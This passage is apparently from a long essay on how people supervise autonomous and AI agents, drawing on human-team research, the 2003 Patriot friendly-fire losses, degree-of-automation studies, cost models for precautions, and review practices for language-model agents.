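Miller illustrates the idea with a reconnaissance mission. The agent, here a drone, spends an hour flying to the search area and another hour searching it. If it has found a target by then, it monitors the target for an hour; otherwise, it flies to an exit point. The supervisor knows this plan and receives very little information during the flight.

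| Time | Message | What the supervisor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | None | The drone is on its way, roughly three-quarters of the distance to the area, and will start searching at 1:00 |
| 1:30 | "Target found" | It will stay to monitor the target from 2:00 to 3:00 |
| 2:10 | "Monitoring" | It found a target during the search |
| 2:10 | None | It is either monitoring a target or leaving |

At 0:45 the supervisor knows, without receiving a word, what the drone is doing, why, and what comes next. These are the three levels of the SAT model. At 2:10 the supervisor learns from one word what the drone is doing and why.

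The supervisor's picture can be wrong if the drone has met a headwind, turned back or crashed, but it will look just as complete. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the drone has left its plan by 0:45, and that it reports 70% of such departures. If the radio works and the supervisor hears nothing, the chance that the drone is off its plan drops to 0.10 × 0.30 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30), or about 3%. If the radio is jammed, the chance stays at 10%, because the supervisor would hear nothing either way. A supervisor who doesn't know about the jamming will be too confident, so it helps to agree on a short message at fixed times, even when all is well.

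A plan is still partly useful after something disrupts it. If the drone springs a fuel leak while monitoring, both sides already know roughly where it is, how far it has to fly home, and that it will have to stop monitoring early. They need to discuss only what the plan did not cover, such as whether the drone should stay another ten minutes.

### Evidence from human teams

Miller draws partly on research showing that good teams often talk less than poor ones. *Adaptive Team Coordination* (Entin and Serfaty, 1999) tested whether teams could learn to do this. The paper distinguishes explicit coordination, in which people ask for what they need, from implicit coordination, in which people supply it before anyone asks. Implicit coordination requires a shared model of the situation and a model of each teammate's job. For example, a lookout who knows that the officer is about to choose a road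 will report a flooded bridge without being asked.

*Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) describes a training experiment from the Navy's TADMUS programme, in which 60 military officers worked in command teams of five on a simulation of a warship's combat information centre. The training taught teams to recognise signs of stress and to shift towards implicit coordination when the work became intense. Trained teams did better than before the training and better than a control group. The gain was largest under high stress, when a supervisor has least time to read.

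Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, analysed data from the same experiment and found that high stress still weakened the teams' communication and coordination. The best teams also reported higher workload than the others, so anticipating colleagues' needs may itself take effort. The experiment had 60 officers in teams of five, so the comparison covers only about a dozen teams.

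The evidence on debriefs is broader. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.67, meaning that people who debriefed scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than people who did not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a debrief would do better than about 75% of people without one. The improvement is often given as "about 25%", which probably refers to this rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, so it doesn't imply that a debriefed crew will find 25% more targets.

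ACU, an Australian university, rates the quality of this meta-analysis as modest because it combined randomised and non-randomised studies whose results varied widely. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies found a larger average effect (0.79), but ACU rates its quality even lower. Debriefs very probably help, but it is hard to predict how much they will help in any particular setting.

Both lines of evidence concern people working with people, and machines differ from human colleagues in two relevant ways. A human lookout who reported too late can do better after a debrief, but an agent will repeat its mistake unless somebody changes it, so only the human partner learns. A human colleague also notices when the officer looks puzzled and explains without being asked, whereas an agent gives unprompted explanations only where its designers provided for them.

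### Tests with machine agents

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing the idea with a machine. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who believed their pilot was a computer program. The pilot was actually a person in another room following a script.

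Every team had slides and a 40-minute practice mission, but the content differed. In coordination training, the automated pilot sent or asked for essential information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60, to get participants into the habit of sharing it early. In training on the pilot's limits, participants learned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and practised resending a message when the pilot failed to respond. A control group learned only the basic task. The teams then flew five missions in which either equipment or the pilot sometimes failed. In one failure, the pilot flew towards an enemy location while reporting that it was on course.

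| Result | Coordination training | Training on the agent's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Information shared before anyone asked | More than in both other groups | No clear difference from control |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better than control | No clear difference from control |
| Pilot failures overcome | More than control | No clear difference from control |
| Trust in the pilot at the end | No clear difference from control | Higher than in both other groups |

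Johnson and colleagues predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and that training on limits would help with pilot failures. Neither prediction held, and coordination training helped with pilot failures instead. This result is interesting but needs to be replicated. The difference in trust appeared on a single question but not on a longer questionnaire.

In automated driving, *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that malfunctions and takeover requests temporarily reduced people's trust in the car, and that information given beforehand prevented this drop. Steady trust is useful if it stops people from abandoning a generally good agent after one failure, but in the drone experiment it did not come with better handling of failures. The warning in that experiment was also very general. Telling people that an agent makes mistakes is much less useful than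 telling them which mistakes it makes and what those look like on the screen.

In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) apply Miller's proposal to an aid that recommends how to stop small hostile drones. The aid sometimes acts automatically, which confuses operators who don't know when it will do so. It also doesn't explain why an action is unavailable. In their design, operators would learn the aid's purpose in training and its methods in a briefing before each mission, see briefer information during the mission, and review the aid's behaviour afterwards. Barber and colleagues propose an experiment to measure the benefits. Until someone completes a test of this kind with a real agent and real supervisors, the case for displaced transparency rests mostly on evidence from human teams.

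### What preparation can and cannot supply

Preparation works for facts that don't change between the briefing and the end of the mission. The convoy officer's needs divide fairly clearly into those that meet this condition and those that don't.

| What the officer needs | Can it come before the mission? |
|---|---|
| To know that the route agent ignores weak bridges | Yes, in one sentence |
| To know that the threat agent mistakes buses for tankers in poor light | Yes, if somebody has discovered the pattern |
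| To be able to plan a route by hand when the route agent fails | Yes, with practice, though the skill fades |
| To know that the route agent has just switched to an old map | No |
| To know whether this truck's position is a live reading | Only if it follows from something the officer can see |

The last row applies to the display that reads "TRACK" for both live and extrapolated positions. An instructor can teach the officer that the sensor agent extrapolates when trees block its view. If the agent does this every time a truck goes under trees, and the officer can see that the truck has gone under them, the officer can work out which kind of position is on the screen, so training makes up for the missing symbol. But if the agent sometimes keeps its view through gaps in the trees, the officer sees the same thing in both cases, and training can't teach the officer to tell them apart. The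 officer can only learn to doubt the displayed position of every truck near trees.

Even where training can replace the symbol, the officer has to rely on memory instead of the display. He or she must notice each truck that passes under trees, recall the rule and keep track of which positions are doubtful, all while overseeing three other agents. Time pressure made Tatasciore and Loft's participants less accurate even when the useful information was in front of them, and information held only in memory is probably easier to lose.

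### The ironies of automation

Training people to take over from an agent is difficult because they need more skill than someone who does the job by hand every day, yet have less chance to acquire it. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. Designers automate work because they consider people slow or unreliable, and then leave people the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Skills fade without use, so someone who has mostly watched will be out of practice when that happens. The situation will probably be unusual too, and so require more skill, because the automation would have handled an ordinary one.

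Bainbridge noticed that many early supervisors of automated plants had previously run them manually and relied on that experience, which their successors would lack. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because those systems give them the fewest chances to learn. If the route agent fails once in 400 trips and an officer makes 100 trips a year, the officer has to take over about once every four years. A monthly simulator session would provide 48 rehearsals in that time.

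Simulators help only with faults that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge also found it odd to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on their judgement when the procedures run out. Practising with disruptions is a partial remedy, because people learn how to adapt as well as what to do. According to *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010), teams that trained this way on a simulated drone were better prepared for new situations than teams trained in other ways, but these, too, were human teams.

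Another objection to relying on training is that a better display would solve the problem more reliably. Once an organisation adds the extra mark to "TRACK", it works for every officer from the first day. With training, the organisation has to teach the lesson about trees to every new officer, and officers forget it between missions and find it hardest to recall under stress. Reminders to watch the mode labels had failed airline pilots in much the same way. Safety engineers therefore rank training below design as a way to control a hazard. If an accident follows, investigators may also blame the officer for forgetting the lesson, which makes the display less likely to change.

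The objection is strong when a designer could fix the display but hasn't. It is weaker for equipment already in service, where a software change may take years and training can start much sooner. It does not apply to skills such as planning by hand, which no display can provide.

### Patriot and the friendly-fire losses of 2003

The US Army introduced the Patriot air-defence system in the early 1980s. Each unit, called a battery, has a control station where two crew members supervise software that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically. A third crew member handles communications. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

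On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the software's criteria for this kind of missile were too broad for the weapons Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which limited its contact with a headquarters that had a wider picture.

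Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. Between the two losses, a US F-16 pilot had attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but no one was injured.

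According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, more than the 15 seconds that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite for an operator's veto. But neither extra time nor training would have made up for what the crew could not observe. The symbol on the screen showed how the software had classified the object, but not how loosely the object fitted that category. No answer to the query could mean an enemy weapon or broken equipment on a friendly aircraft, and the crew had no good way to tell which.

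Training could have given the crew a better sense of the odds. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later estimated that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, if the software recognised every real missile and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 4,000 as a missile, half of its "missile" labels would still be wrong. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to look for other evidence before firing. According to the British inquiry, the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

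John Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory studied how automation had changed the Patriot crews' job. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) attributes an "unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly forces to misclassified tracks. It does not recommend going back to manual control. Patriot had also destroyed ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while running fully automatically under a person's supervision, and incoming weapons are too fast for anything else.

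Hawley and colleagues describe an operator who once engaged threats one at a time and now manages a set of resources against many. They identify two main problems with this change, loss of situation awareness and loss of skill. They found that the air-defence community did not understand well what this supervisory job involves or how to prepare people for it. They wanted system design, job aids and operator selection, as well as training, to reflect the change, so they largely agree with those who object to using training as a repair. In a later paper, Hawley and Mares set a demanding standard for supervisory control, that soldiers rather than the system must make the final decision to fire.

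In 2005, the Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more awareness and control of engagements through changes to software, displays and training. The Army has since been working on a larger system that connects Patriot with other sensors and missiles. More sensors could help a crew check a doubtful track, but the crew would also have more automation to understand.

### Interviews with Patriot soldiers

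Years after the losses, soldiers still considered that understanding incomplete. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They asked each one to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, from 1 (least) to 8 (most).

| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
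| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to combine critical information into a picture of the situation | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one piece of information | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what the system is doing and will do next | 4.3 |
| Identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 3.0 |
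| Managing system settings and controlling fire at the same time | 2.8 |

The top of the list supports training, since instructors can teach how the system works. Surprisingly, soldiers ranked track identification sixth and uncritical acceptance of the system's advice seventh, near the bottom of the list, although both were central to the losses in 2003. Later improvements may have reduced these problems, or people who rely too much on a system may not notice that they do. Warrant officers who specialise in the system were more worried about automation bias than other soldiers, which fits the second explanation, though Drzymala and colleagues consider the groups too small for a firm comparison. A forced ranking also shows only relative concern, so a score of 3.0 does not mean that soldiers thought the problem harmless.

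Drzymala and colleagues identified six skills for training to develop: managing the crew's resources, making decisions, interpreting information, maintaining situation awareness, operating the system and staying vigilant. They also proposed seven training interventions. Interviews can show what experienced people worry about, but not whether these interventions reduce mistaken attacks. Testing that would require a trial similar to those in TADMUS, with friendly aircraft among the tracks and a count of how many the crews fire on.

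The researchers also asked which single skill would help most. Of 31 answers, eight were about knowledge of the system, seven were about critical or adaptive thinking, and six were about acquiring and remembering knowledge. Soldiers connected this last skill with how much they had to read to stay up to date with the system.

### Training for agents that change

Agents that change every few weeks are harder to keep up with. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There’s no “I” in HAT*, point out that developers update agents faster than people learn, and that the people who work with an agent may not know what changed or why. They suggest choosing people who are adaptable and comfortable with ambiguity. Such people may be more patient with an update, but that won't help them find out that the route agent has started using a different map.

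Good training can cause errors after an agent is updated, and the best-trained officers may be the most confident in the outdated rules. Suppose a new version of the route agent checks bridges but no longer checks for floods. An officer who has learned to check every bridge and rely on the agent for floods will now check bridges unnecessarily and miss flooded roads.

Two copies of an agent that learns during use can come to behave differently, so an officer who moves to another convoy may find that an agent with the same name doesn't act as expected. Language-model agents can also vary between runs of the same version on the same task, so a single rehearsal shows only one possible behaviour. If an agent makes a certain error in 5% of runs, an officer who watches ten runs has a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The officer would need to watch 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing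 it at least once. It is more efficient for engineers to run the agent many times and include the failures they find in the training.

*Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rehearsals for people who supervise a swarm of Norwegian military drones. Trainees first learn what the swarm can do alone in surroundings that are simple or complex, and stable or fast-changing. It might handle three tasks in calm surroundings, but only one in the most difficult ones, with a lot of human help. Trainees then practise noticing when conditions shift. Finally, they plan and run simulated missions in which they choose how closely to work with the swarm, and get feedback on that choice.

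Stensrud and colleagues want the tasks and limits of a system analyzed again for each new version, since an update may change which tasks the system can manage alone. They have proposed experiments on this method but have not yet tested it. The analysis takes time, so it suits a swarm that changes once a year better than a software agent that changes every month.

For faster updates, a team could keep a library of past situations and run the old and new versions of the agent through them. If the route agent makes a different choice in 14 of 200 stored situations, the officer can rehearse only those 14. The comparison will miss differences in situations that the library doesn't contain. A commander could also freeze the agent's version for the length of an operation, so that what the officer learned beforehand still applies. Any fault the developers repair in the meantime would then remain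 in the convoy's copy until the operation ends, and someone would have to tell the officer about it.

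## Accepting lower performance as mission risk rises

Commanders who freeze an agent's version give up improvements to keep it predictable. They can make a similar trade-off when displays and training can't give the officer enough insight into the agents, by having the agents do less or work more slowly so the officer can keep up. How much performance they should give up depends on mission risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of a harmful outcome.

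### Ways to give up performance

| Measure | In the convoy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer agents | Switch off the threat agent | Somebody else has to rank the vehicles, or nobody does |
| Slower tempo | Drive more slowly, so that decisions come less often | Later arrival and more time on an exposed road |
| Mandatory checks | Confirm the bridge's load limit before approving a detour | Time spent on every detour, including the good ones |
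| Narrower range of tasks | Let the route agent propose only recently surveyed roads | No proposal when only other roads are open |
| Lower degree of automation | Have the route agent show travel times without recommending a road | Slower choices, and some worse ones when the agent would have been right |
| Manual work | Plan the route on a map | The most time, plus the officer's own mistakes |

Some of these tradeoffs are easy to estimate. The mixed set of four agents described earlier kept the officer busy 78% of the time. Without the threat agent, that figure falls to 58%. The officer then has time to look at the drone picture but also has to judge more vehicles from it.

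Manual work isn't always safer. In the Air Force's third DASH experiment, people produced far more unworkable plans than the best AI tools did. A commander who switched off such a tool because it occasionally produced a bad plan could easily end up with worse plans.

Organisations can also combine several measures. *HERA* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that measures quantum devices in one of two modes. In the more restricted mode, the agent writes each measurement step and a person runs it. In the other, the agent runs the steps itself, but only after the operator grants permission and the agent confirms a list of conditions, such as the magnet being at zero field. Some operations need the operator's consent and others are banned. If the agent identifies any safety concern, it stops, tells the operator and returns to the restricted mode until the operator grants permission again.

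Stopping as a precaution works well in a laboratory, where pausing an experiment usually does no harm. But a convoy that stops on an exposed road may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. Before a commander relies on this precaution, somebody has to work out where the convoy can safely stop.

Restricting an agent to a narrower range of tasks is only useful if people can tell when it is about to leave that range. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest warning the operator when the agent nears the limit of its range, but note that the limit can be hard to detect. They also suggest designing the agent for a wider range than expected use requires, so that ordinary use stays away from the limit. A commander can get a similar effect by permitting a narrower range than the engineers have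 tested.

The choice of mandatory check matters a lot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents worked together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate reviewer who read that evidence could have caught many of the errors without collecting anything new. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because the agent would often have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. A language model annotated the runs. Because all of them had failed, the analysis can't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise in successful runs.

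### What more automation gains and loses

Of these measures, lowering the degree of automation has the most research behind it. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions from least to most automated, ranked the results similarly, and calculated how well the two orders matched. The statistic they used, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

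| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, though possibly by chance |

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It was strongest when the automation went from analysing a situation to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to rest on only two experiments. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, which helps them when they have to take over.

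In the convoy example, the boundary falls between a map that shows travel times and an agent that recommends turning off at the next junction. If losing the route agent mid-mission would be disastrous, the officer should keep making some of the choices manually. The analysis does not support a general rule that medium automation is best, since each increase in automation seemed to bring both benefits and risks. It also used only ranks, so it doesn't show how large those benefits and risks would be.

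In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots controlled weapon release. The pilots responded faster in a monitoring task than when the system was fully automatic. By contrast, Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found the lowest workload and the most consistent performance at the highest level of automation in a complex control task. Workload was lower even during disruptions, although a middle level provided much of the benefit.

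A designer could also keep a simple aid running beside a more powerful one. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, where the simple aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. The results suggest the combination could help when only the powerful aid fails. When the highlighting failed too, people were worse at detecting the failure, probably because they relied on it to show where to look. The convoy's agents share a sensor feed, so a simple backup using the same feed could fail along with the agent it backs up.

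The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from work with experts. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that experiments on simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting performance in complex systems, because the two differ in kind. They then tested the effect with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

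Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The failure was a plant valve that did not close. The automation, an aid for following procedures, kept working, so the crews never had to cope without it. To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked crews how important various readings were, not what they currently showed. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

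The reply is convincing about what the experiment tested, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. Most of the 18 original experiments used students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex real work "remains an open issue". Their distinction between two kinds of failure is still useful. If a bridge collapses while the route agent is working, more automation should help the officer find another road. If the route agent itself fails, an officer who has relied on it for everything will probably have the most trouble taking over.

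According to slides from NASA, transparency can reduce the problems that come with a higher degree of automation, because it supports situation awareness. If so, a commander can automate more when the agents are easy to observe. But this depends on the display. In the nuclear experiment, crews detected fewer deviations when they had extra screens about an agent.

### When a precaution pays for itself

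A simple calculation shows how the best precaution changes as the consequences of error grow. Suppose a share *p* of an agent's proposals is wrong, the officer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, each missed error causes a loss *L*, and the precaution costs *d* per proposal. The expected cost of a proposal is then:

expected cost = *p*(1 − *c*)*L* + *d*

In this invented example, one proposal in ten is wrong (*p* = 0.1). The officer can approve quickly, approve quickly after training on the agent's typical errors, or check each proposal slowly. The time spent on training is divided across all the proposals it helps with.

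| Precaution | *c* | *d* | Expected cost | If *L* = 10 | If *L* = 40 | If *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 0.3 | 0 | 0.07*L* | 0.7 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05*L* + 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Slow checking | 0.8 | 2 | 0.02*L* + 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Quick approval is the best choice when the loss from an error is below 25, training is best between 25 and 50, and slow checking is best above 50. Slow checking takes more time than it saves if a wrong detour would only delay the convoy by a few minutes, but it is worthwhile if the detour could put a truck on a collapsing bridge.

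This assumes that the loss from checking is the same however much is at stake. In an urgent mission, delay can also do harm, and that harm tends to grow with the stakes. While the officer studies a map, the truck gets closer to the junction and the patients at the field hospital wait longer. Suppose this delay adds 0.06*L* to the expected loss from slow checking, bringing it to 0.08*L* + 2. This is higher than the 0.07*L* from quick approval for any value of *L*, so slow checking never has the lowest expected loss, even when a mistake would be catastrophic.

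Smaller delay costs leave room for slow checking, but not much:

| Cost of the delay | Slow checking is cheapest when |
|---|---|
| None | *L* is above 50 |
| 0.01*L* | *L* is above 75 |
| 0.02*L* | *L* is above 150 |
| 0.03*L* or more | Never |

Training keeps its advantage because the organisation provides it before the mission. A better display can have the same advantage if it raises *c* without slowing the officer down. A commander can also lower *p* by narrowing what the agent may propose. If limiting the route agent to surveyed roads reduced its errors from 10% to 2%, and the lost detours added 1 to the expected loss per proposal, the expected loss from quick approval would be 0.014*L* + 1. That is lower than for any of the other choices once *L* is above about 18. But if the surveyed roads are all blocked when the convoy most needs a way out, the lost detours will add far more than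 1.

The formula can also be used to decide whether to plan by hand. With slow checking, 2% of all proposals are wrong and get past the officer. Manual planning would have to produce bad routes less than 2% of the time, by a large enough margin to justify the extra time it takes.

The calculation leaves out the losses from refusing good proposals, which stricter checking may increase. It also uses only averages, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 10. A commander may be able to absorb many small delays but not the loss of a single truck. A separate limit on the chance of the worst outcome would cover this. The hardest problem in practice is that few organisations know *p* or *c* for their own agents and staff, so they choose a precaution without the numbers needed to justify it.

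### Step limits and human review in current systems

Many organisations that use language-model agents already give up performance for control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in trial or regular use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% reported that their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the order of tasks in advance. One agent that investigates software faults can write a report for an engineer but can't change the live system.

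The survey ended in October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' own contacts, so the percentages may not describe agents in general or those in use now. A step limit is also a crude control, because ten searches may do less harm than one payment. Most importantly, 66% of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. These teams mostly match the part of the example where delay does almost no harm, so a convoy can't simply copy them.

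Another approach is to have people review only the results most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much review this takes for 16 agent systems that answered 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in each answer, and answers with confidence below a threshold went to review. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. A system qualified if the researchers could be 95% confident that the agent and reviewers together would be right at least 76% of the time.

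| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of answers sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated share right with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to its errors. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers Sonnet 5 did not send for review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. An organisation that compared the systems only on accuracy would miss this difference.

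The review shares depend partly on how finely each system reports its confidence. Both systems ended up well above the 76% target, partly because the researchers added a safety margin by choosing thresholds that reached at least 81% on the first half of the cases, and partly because the thresholds could only move in steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could qualify only if a person reviewed every answer. Raising the target to 85% meant that every system needed review of more than 90% of its answers.

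No clinicians reviewed the answers in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would be right 90% of the time, which may be optimistic. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) measured how consistently clinicians judged the urgency of readings from patients monitored at home. Clinicians who graded the same cases twice matched their first answer 75.8% of the time on average, and pairs of clinicians agreed on 59.7% of cases.

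If each case has one right answer, at least one of two clinicians who disagree must be wrong. They disagreed on 40.3% of cases, so their average error rate was at least half that, and reviewers like them would be right at most about 80% of the time. That is just below the 80.5% required for GPT-5.4 to qualify, though it could be enough for Sonnet 5. The two tasks differ, and urgency may not always have one right answer, so this is not an estimate of reviewers' accuracy in the first study. It is a reason for an organisation that sends more work to people as risk rises to measure how often those people are right.

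### How institutions accept the remaining risk

The US military's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. Engineers should eliminate it through design if they can. Otherwise, they should reduce it by changing the design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures, training and protective equipment last. They should therefore make the route agent exclude weak bridges, or block any route over a bridge without a known load limit, before they consider a warning on the officer's screen or, as a last resort, training officers to check the bridges.

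Some risk usually remains, and someone with enough authority has to accept it formally. Engineers first rate each hazard by severity and probability, and a table converts the two ratings into a low, medium, serious or high risk. Under US defence acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a high one goes to the senior acquisition official of the service concerned. Representatives of the system's future users also have to agree to serious and high risks. These rules make a named person responsible for each decision, and they make large risks harder to accept than small ones.

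Probability is hard to rate for agents because nobody may know how often a threat agent will mistake a bus for a tanker. The standard acknowledges this difficulty for software failures, so it bases the thoroughness of software testing on severity and on how much control the software has. Software that acts alone needs the most testing, while software that only informs a decision needs less unless a person has to act on its information immediately to prevent an accident. By that reasoning, a decision aid with a fifty-second deadline needs nearly as much testing as an agent that acts.

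The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

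The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the convoy's agents. Its effect also depends on how organisations apply it. A provider might try to counter automation bias with a general warning, but in the drone experiment described earlier, telling people that the automated pilot made mistakes did not clearly help them overcome its failures. Evidence that reviewers catch errors would be a better sign of effective oversight.

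An approval can also become outdated without anyone noticing. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield across shifts. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the officer who takes over can't tell them apart. The agent's accumulated memory changes its behavior but not its version number, so nothing prompts a new test.

In August 2026 they proposed a different form of approval. They had reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that these do not support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably. Narrower claims are possible, provided that some of the newer testing methods mature. The organisation would declare what remains uncertain, set conditions under which its evidence expires, and make someone responsible for each. For the route agent, an approval of this kind might look like this:

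| Part of the approval | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, on roads surveyed in the past 30 days, at most 1 in 200 proposed routes crosses a bridge too weak for the convoy |
| Evidence | 1,000 simulated trips, each repeated five times to see how much the proposals vary |
| Declared uncertainty | Nobody has tested the agent with false road reports from an opponent |
| Expiry | After 90 days, after any update, or after two weak bridges in service |
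| Owner | A named officer who can suspend the agent |

A commander planning a night trip can see at once that this approval doesn't cover it, which a general statement that the agent is "95% accurate" would not show. However, the convoy has to do without the agent whenever conditions fall outside the claim or the approval has lapsed, which could happen in the middle of an operation. Somebody also has to keep repeating the tests.

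A claim about an agent's performance should state the conditions under which it holds, because results often don't carry over to new surroundings. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) gives the example of a system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes that was as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Developers of driverless cars can describe permitted conditions fairly well by weather, road type and speed. This is harder in war because an opponent will try to push the agent outside the limits its owners set.

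The proposal has not been tested as a whole. Richard and colleagues did not assess how to show that a person can supervise the system, because that requires experiments with people. They also left the approving authority to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. A commander who knows that the risk is, for example, 1 in 200 still has to decide whether tonight's delivery is worth it.

### Whether operators become more careful

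Commanders could avoid many of these losses if officers checked more carefully of their own accord when more was at stake. In the formula, *c* would then rise with *L*. When *L* is 100, the expected loss is 7 with quick approval and 4 with slow checking. Quick approval would match slow checking only if the officer caught 60% of the wrong proposals instead of 30%, without taking any longer.

There is only weak evidence that people oversee automated aids better when mission risk is higher. Students in the 2025 vehicle-choice experiment were no more accurate on high-risk missions, although participants in an earlier experiment checked more when risk was higher. Some software developers report reviewing important code more strictly, but they can usually take as long as they need.

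High stakes often come with time pressure, which makes careful checking harder. Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which agents keep reassigning tasks as military units' circumstances change. The agents' speed determines how many items each officer has to monitor, so officers have the least time for each decision when the fighting is most intense. Approval can also become a habit as the agents prove reliable, and when people approve almost everything, the agents are in effect making the decisions.

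Larwood and colleagues say that an operator who repeatedly gets advice that takes too long to understand may begin to ignore the aid even when it is right, or follow it without understanding it. They suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, and Richard and colleagues would record each rejection and the reason for it. In these records, a falling rejection rate could mean either that officers are checking less or that the agent has improved.

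Even a conscientious officer can respond only to stakes they can see. An officer who believes that the route agent avoids weak bridges will treat a detour over a weak bridge as routine, with a few minutes' delay as the worst likely result. It is therefore safer to require a check whenever software detects a specified condition, such as a route that crosses a bridge, than to rely on the officer's sense of the stakes.
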